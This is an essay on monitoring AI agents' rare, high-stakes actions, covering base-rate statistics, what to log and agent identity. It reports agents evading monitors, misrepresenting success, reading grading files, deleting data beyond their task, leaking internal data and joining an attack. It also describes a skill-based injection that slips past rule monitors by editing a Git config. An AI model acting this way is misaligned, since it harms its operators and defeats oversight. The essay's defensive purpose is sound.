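# Monitoring AI agents on rare, high-stakes actions that have no behavioral baseline

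## Why rare, high-stakes actions escape ordinary anomaly detection

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, such as running a command, editing a file, querying a database or sending a payment instruction. Each of these actions is a tool call. A company that runs agents can log the calls and use software to check them for trouble. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes this kind of monitoring as automated tracking that flags anomalies while the agent works, then either stops the agent or passes the case to a person.

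Anomaly detection commonly works by comparing new behavior with a record of past behavior, called a baseline, and raising an alarm when the two differ. This suits behavior that repeats often, but it works much less well for consequential actions, which could cause large harm that is hard to undo. Examples include a large bank transfer or a production deployment, which releases new software to customers. An agent may take such an action only a few times a year, which leaves very little past behavior to learn from.

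### How an alarm learns what is normal

Banks have used anomaly detection on payment cards for decades. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes how a bank compares each new transaction with what it expects from that customer or from customers in general, or with known frauds. Some people keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, so a television bought on the petrol card can set off an alarm. Cumulative spending on an account also tends to climb in a nearly straight line, so a sudden jump is worth investigating. The bank turns these comparisons into suspicion scores and investigates the highest ones. Bolton and Hand caution that statistics alone can seldom establish fraud. A high score shows that a record is unusual or resembles past frauds, and someone still has to find out why.

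Insider-threat alarms apply the same logic to employee behavior, looking for harm done, on purpose or not, by someone with legitimate access. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of that name, which Google has run since 2018. Each time an employee opens a document, queries a database table or visits an internal site, the system describes the employee by role, team, projects and meetings, and the resource mainly by who has used it before. Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers, and training pulls the two lists close together for ordinary accesses. A larger distance between them gives the access a higher anomaly score, which can raise an alarm. An engineer who opens a neighboring team's design document gets a low score, while one who opens the financial plans of a division nobody on the team has ever worked with gets a high score.

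Researchers have begun to apply anomaly detection to agents. *TraceAegis* (2025) classifies an agent's whole run as normal or abnormal based on its sequence of tool calls, including their inputs and outputs. The method doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, because a gateway between the agent and its tools can record all the data the method uses.

### Four rates

Whether this kind of alarm is worth having depends on four quantities. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that the monitor flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of wrong actions that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all actions of a kind that are wrong, which doesn't depend on the monitor. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a wrong action. It depends on the other three, and it is what the person answering the alarms notices.

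A detector can have low precision even when it classifies nearly all records correctly. Bolton and Hand consider a detector that correctly classifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones, where 1 record in 1,000 is fraudulent. Among 100,000 records, it flags 99 of the 100 frauds and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate records, so about 9% of its alarms are real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) does the same calculation for computer break-ins. A small site might produce a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the security officer to have stopped responding by then.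 Google's problem is larger. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that for a company with 10 million logged events a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 10,000 alerts daily. They report a rate of 0.0003% for single suspicious accesses, which would reduce the daily alerts to 30.

### A company with 50 agents

A hypothetical company runs 50 agents, which together make 200,000 tool calls a month. 200 of these calls are consequential: 20 large transfers, 60 uses of an administrator credential (a login with broad rights over the company's systems) and 120 production deployments. In this example, 1 in 1,000 consequential actions is wrong.

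| Consequential action | Per month, all agents | Per month, average agent | Average wait for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfer | 20 | 0.4 | 50 months |
| Use of an administrator credential | 60 | 1.2 | 17 months |
| Production deployment | 120 | 2.4 | 8 months |
| All three | 200 | 4 | 5 months |

The proportions are plausible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by the AI developer's customers appeared irreversible. An AI model classified the calls. The category is broader than the company's 0.1% because it includes emails to customers.

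The assumed error rate of 1 in 1,000 is much less certain. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In some of those sessions, the agent merged code into a project's main branch without authorization. A session contains many actions, so these percentages can't be used directly as error rates per action. But if 2% of the company's consequential actions were wrong, it would face four wrong actions a month instead of one every five months. Anyone who borrows the example should try it with other error rates.

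### Two kinds of rarity

At this company, the action is too rare for a norm to form. Wrong instances of it are rarer still, so a detector also can't learn from labeled failures, which are past cases that someone has marked as wrong.

Card fraud is rare as a share of transactions but still supplies many examples. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that fraud made up only about 0.015% of transactions by number in 2024 on cards issued in the European Economic Area. That base rate is lower than the one assumed for the company. Yet Barclaycard alone was handling some 350 million transactions a year when Bolton and Hand wrote. At a fraud rate of 0.015%, that would include more than 50,000 frauds a year. A card issuer of that size has plenty of data on both normal transactions and fraud.

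Facade, Google's system for detecting insider attacks, was trained only on ordinary employee activity and on artificial anomalies built from it, not on real attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues expect the next insider attack to differ from earlier ones in its people, targets and methods, so a detector trained on old attacks would mostly recognize old attacks. Bolton and Hand say much the same of fraud detectors trained on labeled cases. Facade's designers could train it this way because they had so much ordinary activity to use, tens of billions of actions a year even after they removed duplicates.

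If a company's 50 agents each average about one large transfer every ten weeks, it has too few examples to establish what a usual transfer looks like for any one agent. A detector trained on the whole log may well flag every large transfer as unusual, because nearly all of the log is file edits and database queries. Those alerts don't help the company tell good transfers from bad ones. If it relaxes the threshold until the good transfers pass, a bad one of similar size will probably pass too.

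Organizations with far more agents are also short of labeled failures. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic could assemble only 52 real cases of its coding agent, Claude Code, going too far to test how well a monitor caught them. Each came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary tool calls for measuring the false positive rate. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI had seen sabotage and scheming by its internal agents only in artificial tests.

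In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that one of them had opened. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the investigations. There seem to be no earlier cases from which a detector could have learned to recognize such an event.

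### What goes wrong, and whether a log would show it

Scarce data would matter less if wrong actions looked unusual, but whether they do depends on what caused them. Anthropic's account of auto mode, a feature in which a second model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something its user does not want. An overeager agent works toward the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it came across or deleting something in its way. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect and treats a shared resource as a test copy. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirect the agent toward somebody else's purpose. The fourth reason is misalignment, where the model pursues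 a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it drew up the list, but it tests each model for it.

Anomaly detection probably has the best chance of catching prompt injection, because an attacker's goal often requires something the task does not, such as connecting to an unfamiliar address or paying a new recipient. Facade relies on a similar assumption, that a compromised account will behave differently from others with the same role.

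An overeager action is much harder to spot. Anthropic found that it looks like reasonable problem-solving carried past what the user allowed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of authorization, not ability. In one of its tests, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk, and a third is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup. A log of that session would show a few deletions, which are normal for a cleanup task.

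Honest mistakes can be even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues recreated offline a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. In their version, the agent has to fix a small bug, and the project's tests use the same database as the live site, so running the tests to check the fix wipes the live records. Current models did this in about half the sessions. When the researchers gave the tests a temporary database, the live records survived all 15 sessions. A coding agent runs this test command many times a day, and its wording is the same whether the run is harmful or harmless.

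Misalignment could take any form, and a model with its own goal would have a reason to keep its actions ordinary if it could tell that someone read the log. Researchers in AI control therefore plan oversight as if the model might work against it, so that safety does not depend on the model's good intentions.

On present evidence, most of the harm comes from causes that blend in with normal behavior. Wang and colleagues collected 72 agent incidents that caused real-world harm. Of these, 62 had no attacker, and only 2 were prompt injection. The most common cause, with 23 incidents, was an action on the wrong target. In 21 more, the agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm, and in 10 it acted outside its task. These categories do not exactly match Anthropic's list, but they fall mostly under honest mistakes and overeagerness. The sample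 comes from public reports, so it favors harm that is easy to notice, such as a deleted database, over harm that is harder to notice, such as quiet data theft. Even with a generous allowance for that bias, a monitor that looks for unusual behavior would target the smaller part of the problem.

Anomaly detection would still have some use. Any message between agents that are supposed to work in isolation departs from their baseline, so the 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face incident would have stood out, and they required no attacker. But in that case the unusual behavior was in the traffic around the attack. For a single transfer or deployment, the useful facts are who requested it and what it will affect, and neither can be learned from how often past transfers occurred. Axelsson distinguishes anomaly detection from policy detection, in which someone decides beforehand what behavior is undesirable.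 Monitors should rely more on policy detection when actions are consequential.

### When a single decision matters

A company could tolerate a monitor with no baseline for a while if it could learn from mistakes without serious harm, which is possible when stakes are low but not when they are high. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions but do care about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system.

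More exactly, let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, and let *k* be the number of decisions made before the system has learned from what it did. Then ρ*k* bounds the damage that can build up before a correction takes effect, and the stakes are low when ρ*k* is small relative to the total value at risk. Edits to files under version control are usually low-stakes because someone can reverse each one. The stakes are high when a single decision can matter. For a large transfer, ρ is roughly the sum transferred, and faster retraining does not help much because the money is gone after one decision. Partnership on AI's examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages.

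At the assumed error rate, the company's first wrong transfer would come after about four years. That transfer would give the monitor its first labeled failure, but it would also be the loss the monitor was meant to prevent.

The small numbers do let a person review every consequential action, without a detector to choose among them. Two hundred a month is about ten per working day, which one person can read with some care, though only one action every five months would be wrong. Kantchelian and colleagues also set a budget of ten audits a day for Facade, but at a company with over 100,000 employees, where it could cover only a small fraction of the activity. An anomaly detector run over all 200,000 tool calls, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would produce about 200 false alarms a month. The reviewer would have just as much to read, most of it about file edits and queries.

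## Listing the consequential actions and recording who took them

The hypothetical company's agents took 200 actions a month of the three consequential kinds, few enough for one person to read. If 0.8% of the agents' tool calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, they would take 1,600 irreversible actions a month, about 80 per working day. Many of those would probably be routine emails. The company therefore needs a way to choose which actions get special treatment.

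### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

Partnership on AI uses three factors to decide how much monitoring an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. Altering critical code has high stakes, while scheduling and summarizing have low ones. An agent has wide affordances if it chooses and combines its own tools and remembers earlier sessions, and narrow ones if it follows a predefined workflow. The table applies these factors to four actions at the company.

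| Action | Stakes | Can anyone undo it? | Agent abilities that raise the risk | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfer | High | Rarely | Adding recipients or changing their account details | Always |
| Use of an administrator credential | As high as the worst thing the credential allows | The company can cancel the credential but can't recall copied data | Choosing and combining tools freely | Always |
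| Production deployment | High if customers depend on the software | Usually, by restoring the old version, unless the new one changed data | Writing its own deployment steps | Always |
| File edit | Usually low | Yes, under version control | Reaching files that control live systems | Only for named files |

Using a credential is the hardest action to judge, because logging in harms nobody by itself. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts the keys, access grants and open sessions available to an agent as part of its potential "blast radius". On that view, a company should rate a credential by everything it gives access to, regardless of how the agent plans to use it.

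Stakes and reversibility depend mostly on the action, while affordances depend on the agent. An agent that pays only invoices a person has already approved can do less harm with a transfer than one that can also edit a supplier's bank details. A reasonable rule is to list any action that could do serious harm before someone could undo it, then use affordances to decide which agents to monitor most closely.

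In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to estimate for an action with almost no history. It is easier to determine what an agent is able to do, since a company can read its permissions. The agencies also want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

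They generally advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than keeping any list. A company that lets agents make payments has already gone beyond that advice. It can still ask whether the agent needs to be able to take each action on the list, because actions that no agent can take don't need monitoring.

### Why the list should name effects

Suppose the company asks an agent to cut storage costs, and the agent decides to delete old backups of the customer database. It could send one command to the storage service, write and run a cleanup script, or edit a configuration file so that the service keeps each daily backup for 1 day instead of 90. In the last case, the service itself deletes the older backups overnight.

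An agent can delete backups with a direct command, with a script, or by changing a setting that makes the storage service delete them, and its log looks different in each case. The command appears as a deletion. The script may appear only as a program that the agent ran, with no record of which files it removed. The changed setting appears as a one-line file edit, normally the least worrying action in the table. The storage service then deletes the backups hours later under its own name, perhaps after the agent has finished its work.

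A list that named only the delete command would miss a script that deletes backups or a change to how long they are kept. An entry such as "a backup disappears before its 90 days are up" covers every way of deleting one early, as long as the storage service reports its deletions. The company also needs an entry for any change to the 90-day period, since that edit is the last chance for someone to save the backups. Neither entry mentions a tool, so both remain valid when the agent gets new ones. Sorting by tool leaves gaps in existing products too. For example, some of Claude Code's actions never reach the model that approves or blocks actions.

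*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed. An agent that already had the correct data on its own machine uploaded it to a public text-sharing site, without authorization, to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A list of dangerous tools would probably have omitted the text-sharing site, but a list of consequences that included "internal data becomes public" would have covered the upload.

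Every list should include deleting or altering logs, because doing so destroys the evidence of other actions. The six agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and to clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent does both. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and running agents where they cannot write to the logs.

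### What to record

For each listed action, the company should keep a short record that a reviewer can read without searching the full logs. The six agencies warn that agent logs are large and often repetitive, which makes it hard to extract anything meaningful from them. A record of the changed backup setting might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Storage agent 14, started directly by a person |
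| Version | Model, instructions and tools as of November 3 |
| Acting for | The infrastructure manager who set the task |
| Credential | Storage administrator key, valid for one hour |
| Target | Backup settings of the live customer database |
| Effect, as reported by the storage service | Backup period cut from 90 days to 1; 89 backups deleted overnight |

The version matters because a new model or new instructions can change how an agent behaves, so old records may not describe the current agent. The company needs the person's name to check whether someone with the authority to request the action did so. It needs the credential to know what else the agent could have reached and what to cancel. The target has to be exact because wrong targets were the most common cause of harm in Wang and colleagues' collection, and an investigator can't tell from an entry that lists only "the database"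 whether the agent changed the live copy or a test copy.

Agents can also start other agents. The six agencies give the example of a payment that results from the combined decisions of a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent. If each keeps its own partial log, nobody may be able to tell which one caused a mistake. The agent field should therefore list every agent in the chain and the person who started it.

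The record of an action's effect should come from a system the agent doesn't control. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. Turner reports similar advice from the NCSC, which wants organizations to keep network, proxy and access logs alongside the agent's transcript and, where possible, make them impossible to alter.

### Watching the agent from outside

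AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues released in October 2026, records the effects of an agent's actions. It runs the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and logs network traffic and system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The log covers every program the agent starts, including scripts. In one run, the agent's own log recorded one action, which was running code to look up seven article titles. The system calls showed that this code had connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications.

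AgentSpy checks each system call against fixed rules to detect attacks, without an AI model. The rules cover reading passwords and private keys, changing files outside the agent's working folder, running programs from untrusted places, gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts that are not on an approved list. Each alert lists the rule, the system call and the program responsible.

The researchers tested the rules on skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task. They chose five skills that each contained an instruction to run a malicious script, and ran each task five times with the instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy flagged 14 of the 18, a miss rate of 22%, and raised no alert in the other 32 runs. With so few runs, the true false positive rate could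 be as high as about 9%.

AgentSpy caught four of the five attacks every time the agent carried them out, and missed the fifth every time. The fifth attack edited a configuration file of Git, the version control program, to add an address to which the agent could later send the project's code. The file was inside the working folder and the agent sent nothing during the test, so none of the rules applied. Bühler and colleagues conclude that catching this attack needs a rule written for the task, such as one that flags any new address when the task gives no reason to add one. The shortened backup period would be similarly hard to catch, because that edit does no damage until another program acts on it.

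Rules of this kind also do little about overeager agents. AgentSpy permits any change inside the working folder, so it would probably have allowed the agent to delete the credentials backup in Qu and colleagues' cleanup test. To catch that deletion, the company would have to list the file by name.

Reading the records did uncover behavior that nobody had planted. In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues had each of three AI models attempt 77 tasks three times. For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read the records of these runs and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 combinations. In eight, the agent had contacted an irrelevant online service, and in six, all with the same model, it had read the files used for grading.

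The experiment also gives some idea of how much ordinary behavior varies. AgentSpy compares two runs by the commands they used, the files they opened and the hosts they contacted. For hosts, let *p*(*r*) and *q*(*r*) be the shares of each run's connections that went to host *r*. The similarity is then the sum over all hosts of the smaller share, divided by the sum of the larger share:

Σ min(*p*(*r*), *q*(*r*)) / Σ max(*p*(*r*), *q*(*r*))

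Two runs with identical shares of connections to each host score 1. If one run divides its connections equally between two hosts and the other uses only one of them, the score is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. AgentSpy does the same for commands and files and averages the three scores. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, repeated runs of the same task averaged 0.60, against 0.30 for sets that included runs of a very different task. Across all three models, the repeated runs were more similar in 92.2% of comparisons. Behavior depends on the task, but a detector would have to tolerate a lot of variation even between runs of the same task.

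AgentSpy did not measurably slow the agents down, but the researchers made only ten runs per condition, so they could have detected only a large delay. AgentSpy also monitors only one machine, which is a more serious limit for the company. During a transfer, it would record a connection to the bank but probably not the amount or the recipient. The company would have to get those details from the bank's records, and information about a deployment's effect from the service that runs the software.

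### When an agent acts under someone else's name

These outside records are much less useful if they attribute the agent's actions to somebody else. Agents often use an employee's login or a service account that several programs share. If an agent pays suppliers through the finance manager's login, the payments become part of the manager's history, and the agent has no separate history to check. A detector trained on the manager's history may learn that payments at three in the morning are normal, and may then miss a thief who makes payments at that hour.

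Logs of actions taken under an agent's own account can also mislead investigators if the account has too many permissions. The six agencies describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection.

Banks also face this problem with agents they didn't deploy. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in October that major US banks had detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents their login details, which most banks forbid. Some agents also appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart and to determine whether a customer had authorized an agent or the agent had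 gained access on its own.

Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. There is more evidence that agents are hard to identify than that they act on their own. According to a 2026 article in Digital Transactions, banks could recognize older bots by their timing, their path through the site and the device they used. The article quotes an expert whose client banks cannot reliably tell an agent from the customer it acts for. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* cites a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention vendor, in which 52% of banks could not separate good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries.

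Mills reports that Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and that most banks allow or plan to allow read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. Read-only access takes transfers off the list of consequential actions because the agent can't make them.

A company has more control over its own agents, and official advice consistently recommends giving each one a separate identity. The NCSC did so in interim advice issued on August 20, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Turner adds that the identity should be distinct from those of human users and that credentials should expire as soon as practical. A proxy can also attach a credential to a request so that the agent never holds the credential. The NCSC also encourages organizations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to attribute,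 for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. This would help a bank, but only with agents whose owners cooperate.

The six agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want the company to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent not on it. For high-impact actions, they recommend issuing credentials only when the agent needs them.

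Common standards are still at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

A company can give its agents separate identities without waiting for a standard, but this won't correct its existing logs. Employees' histories may already contain months of agent activity, which the company should mark or remove before training a detector on those histories.

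## Working out whether a baseline is possible

Once the company has a clean record of its agents' consequential actions, it can work out whether that record is long enough to support an alarm. This takes only arithmetic, and the company can do it before buying or building a detector. Suppose the record covers one year and contains 240 large transfers, and someone has checked them all and found none wrong.

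### The lowest threshold a short record allows

To turn anomaly scores into an alarm, the company has to decide how high is too high. One way is to rank each new score against past ones, which gives a number called a conformal p-value. With *n* past transfers that the company knows to be acceptable, the p-value of a new transfer is

*p* = (1 + number of past transfers that scored at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

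If 11 of the 240 past transfers scored at least as high as the new one, *p* is 12/241, or about 5%. An alarm that fires whenever *p* is 5% or less will flag at most 5% of acceptable transfers on average, whichever detector produced the scores. This is because an acceptable new transfer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable they are (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026, *Beyond Validity*).

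Even a transfer that outscores all *n* earlier ones gets a p-value of 1/(*n* + 1). *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) links this limit to the method's weak assumptions about the data, which rule out very confident statements. After one month, the company has 20 transfers, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. An alarm at 5% would flag about one acceptable transfer a month. An alarm at 0.1% could not fire until the company had 999 past transfers, which would take about four years.

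| Record | Cases per month | Smallest p-value after a year | Months until an alarm at 0.1% can fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfers | 20 | 0.4% | 50 |
| Uses of an administrator credential | 60 | 0.14% | 17 |
| Production deployments | 120 | 0.07% | 8 |
| Large transfers by one average agent | 0.4 | 17% | 2,500 |

A better detector does not remove this limit. Hennhöfer and Preisach consider 1,000 past cases and a batch of 1,000 new ones, with a standard rule that limits the expected share of alarms that are false to 10%. The rule lets the *k* most unusual cases trigger alarms only if all their p-values are at most 0.1 × *k*/1,000. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so *k* must be at least 10. A perfect detector therefore finds every anomaly in a batch that contains ten, but on average only 3% of them in a batch that contains five.

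P-values slightly above the minimum are also unreliable. Only two or three transfers in a year should fall in the most unusual 1%, so an estimate of how rare such transfers are will typically be off by about two-thirds.

### Estimating beyond the largest past case

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small values, offers a way around the limit for anything with a size, such as the amount of a transfer. The company picks a high amount *u*, fits a curve to the transfers above it, and extends the curve past the largest one on record. For a wide range of data, the theory gives the form of the curve:

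P(amount > *x*) ≈ *s* × (1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *s* is the share of transfers above *u*, *σ* sets the scale of the amounts above it, and *ξ* determines how slowly very large amounts become rarer. Suppose 24 of the 240 transfers exceed $100,000, and the fitted values are $40,000 for *σ* and 0.3 for *ξ*. One transfer in 1,000 should then exceed about $500,000, even if the company has never made one that large.

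Twenty-four transfers are too few to estimate *ξ* well. Its standard error is roughly (1 + *ξ*)/√24, or 0.27. Varying *ξ* within one standard error, with *σ* held fixed, gives 1-in-1,000 amounts from about $300,000 to nearly $1 million.

The method also assumes that the transfers are independent, that the process behind them is stable, and that *u* is high enough for the curve to fit. One new supplier with larger invoices could break the second assumption. The method considers only size, so it can't detect an ordinary amount sent to the wrong account.

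### What a year without a wrong transfer shows

A year with no wrong transfers can be used to estimate an upper limit on the agents' error rate. If the true share of wrong transfers is *r*, the chance that *n* independent transfers include no wrong one is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this rate is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for any *n* above 30.

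For 240 transfers, the upper limit is 3/240, or 1.25%. That is more than 12 times the error rate assumed for the company, and would mean three wrong transfers a year. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 transfers without a wrong one, which would take over 12 years. Someone would also need to check each transfer, since a wrong transfer that nobody noticed would be counted as correct.

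*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how probable a clean result is under two possible error rates. For the company, a year with no wrong transfers is 0.89 times as likely if 1 transfer in 1,000 is wrong as it is if 1 in 2,000 is. A manager who considered the two rates equally likely beforehand should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 47%. A single wrong transfer during the year would have raised it to 64%. Kaur finds that in safety tests generally, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean record when failures are rare enough.

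### How often a new payee is normal

Instead of scoring transfers, the company could raise an alarm whenever an agent pays someone new. If 90 of the 240 transfers went to payees that the company paid only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next transfer goes to a new payee is 90/240, or 37.5%. This is the share of transfers whose payee would look new when compared with the other 239 transfers.

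The alarm would fire seven or eight times a month, and even if every wrong transfer went to a new payee, only about 1 alarm in 375 would flag a wrong transfer. At a company with only five one-time payees among its 240 transfers, the estimate would be 2%. The alarm would fire about once every ten weeks and might well be worth having.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents' failures. A tester runs the agent on tasks drawn at random from its expected use, sorts the failures by kind, and estimates the chance that the next run will produce a new kind. For the company's transfers, the simple Good-Turing estimate would be 0/240, because the company has seen no failures. Zero is too optimistic, so the company also needs an upper limit on that chance.

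Li and colleagues provide an upper limit that remains valid even if the tester recalculates it after every run and stops as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary upper limit on the Good-Turing estimate is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance, because each recalculation gives the tester another chance to stop at a misleadingly low value.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose the company finds a detector that catches 90% of wrong consequential actions and flags 5% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 consequential actions, 100 would be wrong at the assumed rate of 1 in 1,000. The detector would flag 90 of these, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 acceptable actions. Its precision would be 90/5,085, or 1.8%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*,

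precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With 200 consequential actions a month, the company would get ten false alarms a month and one correct alarm about every five and a half months. Whether that is too many false alarms depends on how the burden of a review compares with the harm of a wrong action.

Ignoring *b* in this formula is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer 2000 version of Axelsson's paper on computer break-ins, also shows that catching more of the wrong actions helps surprisingly little. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases precision only from 58% to 66%.

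The false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson cites research on power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false.

A detector that catches 90% of wrong transfers would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of the company's alarms to be right. A conformal alarm with that rate needs about 1,100 past transfers, or more than four and a half years of records. The company should expect one of those transfers to be wrong. If nobody noticed it, the baseline would include it as an acceptable case, and a second transfer that looked equally unusual would not set off the alarm.

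### Checking fewer actions

The company can cut false alarms by checking only the actions on its list. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's auto mode on ordinary tool calls. A monitor with that rate would raise 800 false alarms a month if it checked all 200,000 of the company's tool calls, but about one if it checked only the 200 consequential ones. Auto mode missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If both rates held for the company's consequential actions, about one alarm in six would be correct.

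The 0.4% false positive rate may not hold for large transfers, because ordinary tool calls are mostly easy to judge. At this company, 10,000 tool calls would include only about ten consequential ones. If a monitor wrongly flagged all ten, its overall false positive rate would rise by 0.1 percentage points. A low rate on ordinary traffic is therefore very weak evidence of how often a monitor wrongly flags large transfers.

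Harder tasks can produce much higher false alarm rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in three coding products on 128 development and operations tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The users' requests often left some limits unstated. The checkers blocked 10% to 37% of the authorized actions, and Claude Code's had the highest rate, at 19 of 52. At 37%, the company would get 74 false alarms a month from its 200 consequential actions.

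Yang and colleagues used a newer version of the product than Anthropic did, and different tasks, so the 37% does not show that Anthropic's figure was wrong. But even a single checker's rate varied between tasks. The checker in OpenAI's Codex blocked 10% of authorized actions in the operations tasks and 0.7% in a set of prompt-injection tasks.

Miss rates have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a miss rate of 7% on synthetic attacks and warns against taking it as the rate on real traffic. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

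The company should therefore measure the false positive rate on its own consequential actions, though this takes time. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 200 actions in a month, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three.

### Fifty agents, one model

These calculations mostly treat each action as independent evidence, which it may not be. If the company's 50 agents run on the same model, they probably share its faults, so 50 agents that handle the same kind of invoice correctly may provide little more evidence than one.

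Suppose the year's 240 transfers had been 20 regular payments, each made 12 times. If copies of a model always handled the same payment the same way, the record would contain only 20 independent decisions. The upper limit on the agents' error rate would then be about 14% instead of 1.25%.

Real agents vary more than that. In Bühler and colleagues' experiment, repeated runs of the same task by one model had an average similarity of only 0.60. The company's 240 transfers probably give more evidence than a handful of independent cases would, but less than 240 would. It is hard to be more exact without measuring how often the agents fail together.

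Kaur's calculations also require roughly independent trials. If a model detects that it is being tested and uses a single strategy throughout, adding trials reveals nothing beyond that strategy. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a related problem with AI developers' published figures. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts. Neither count can simply be treated as a number of independent trials.

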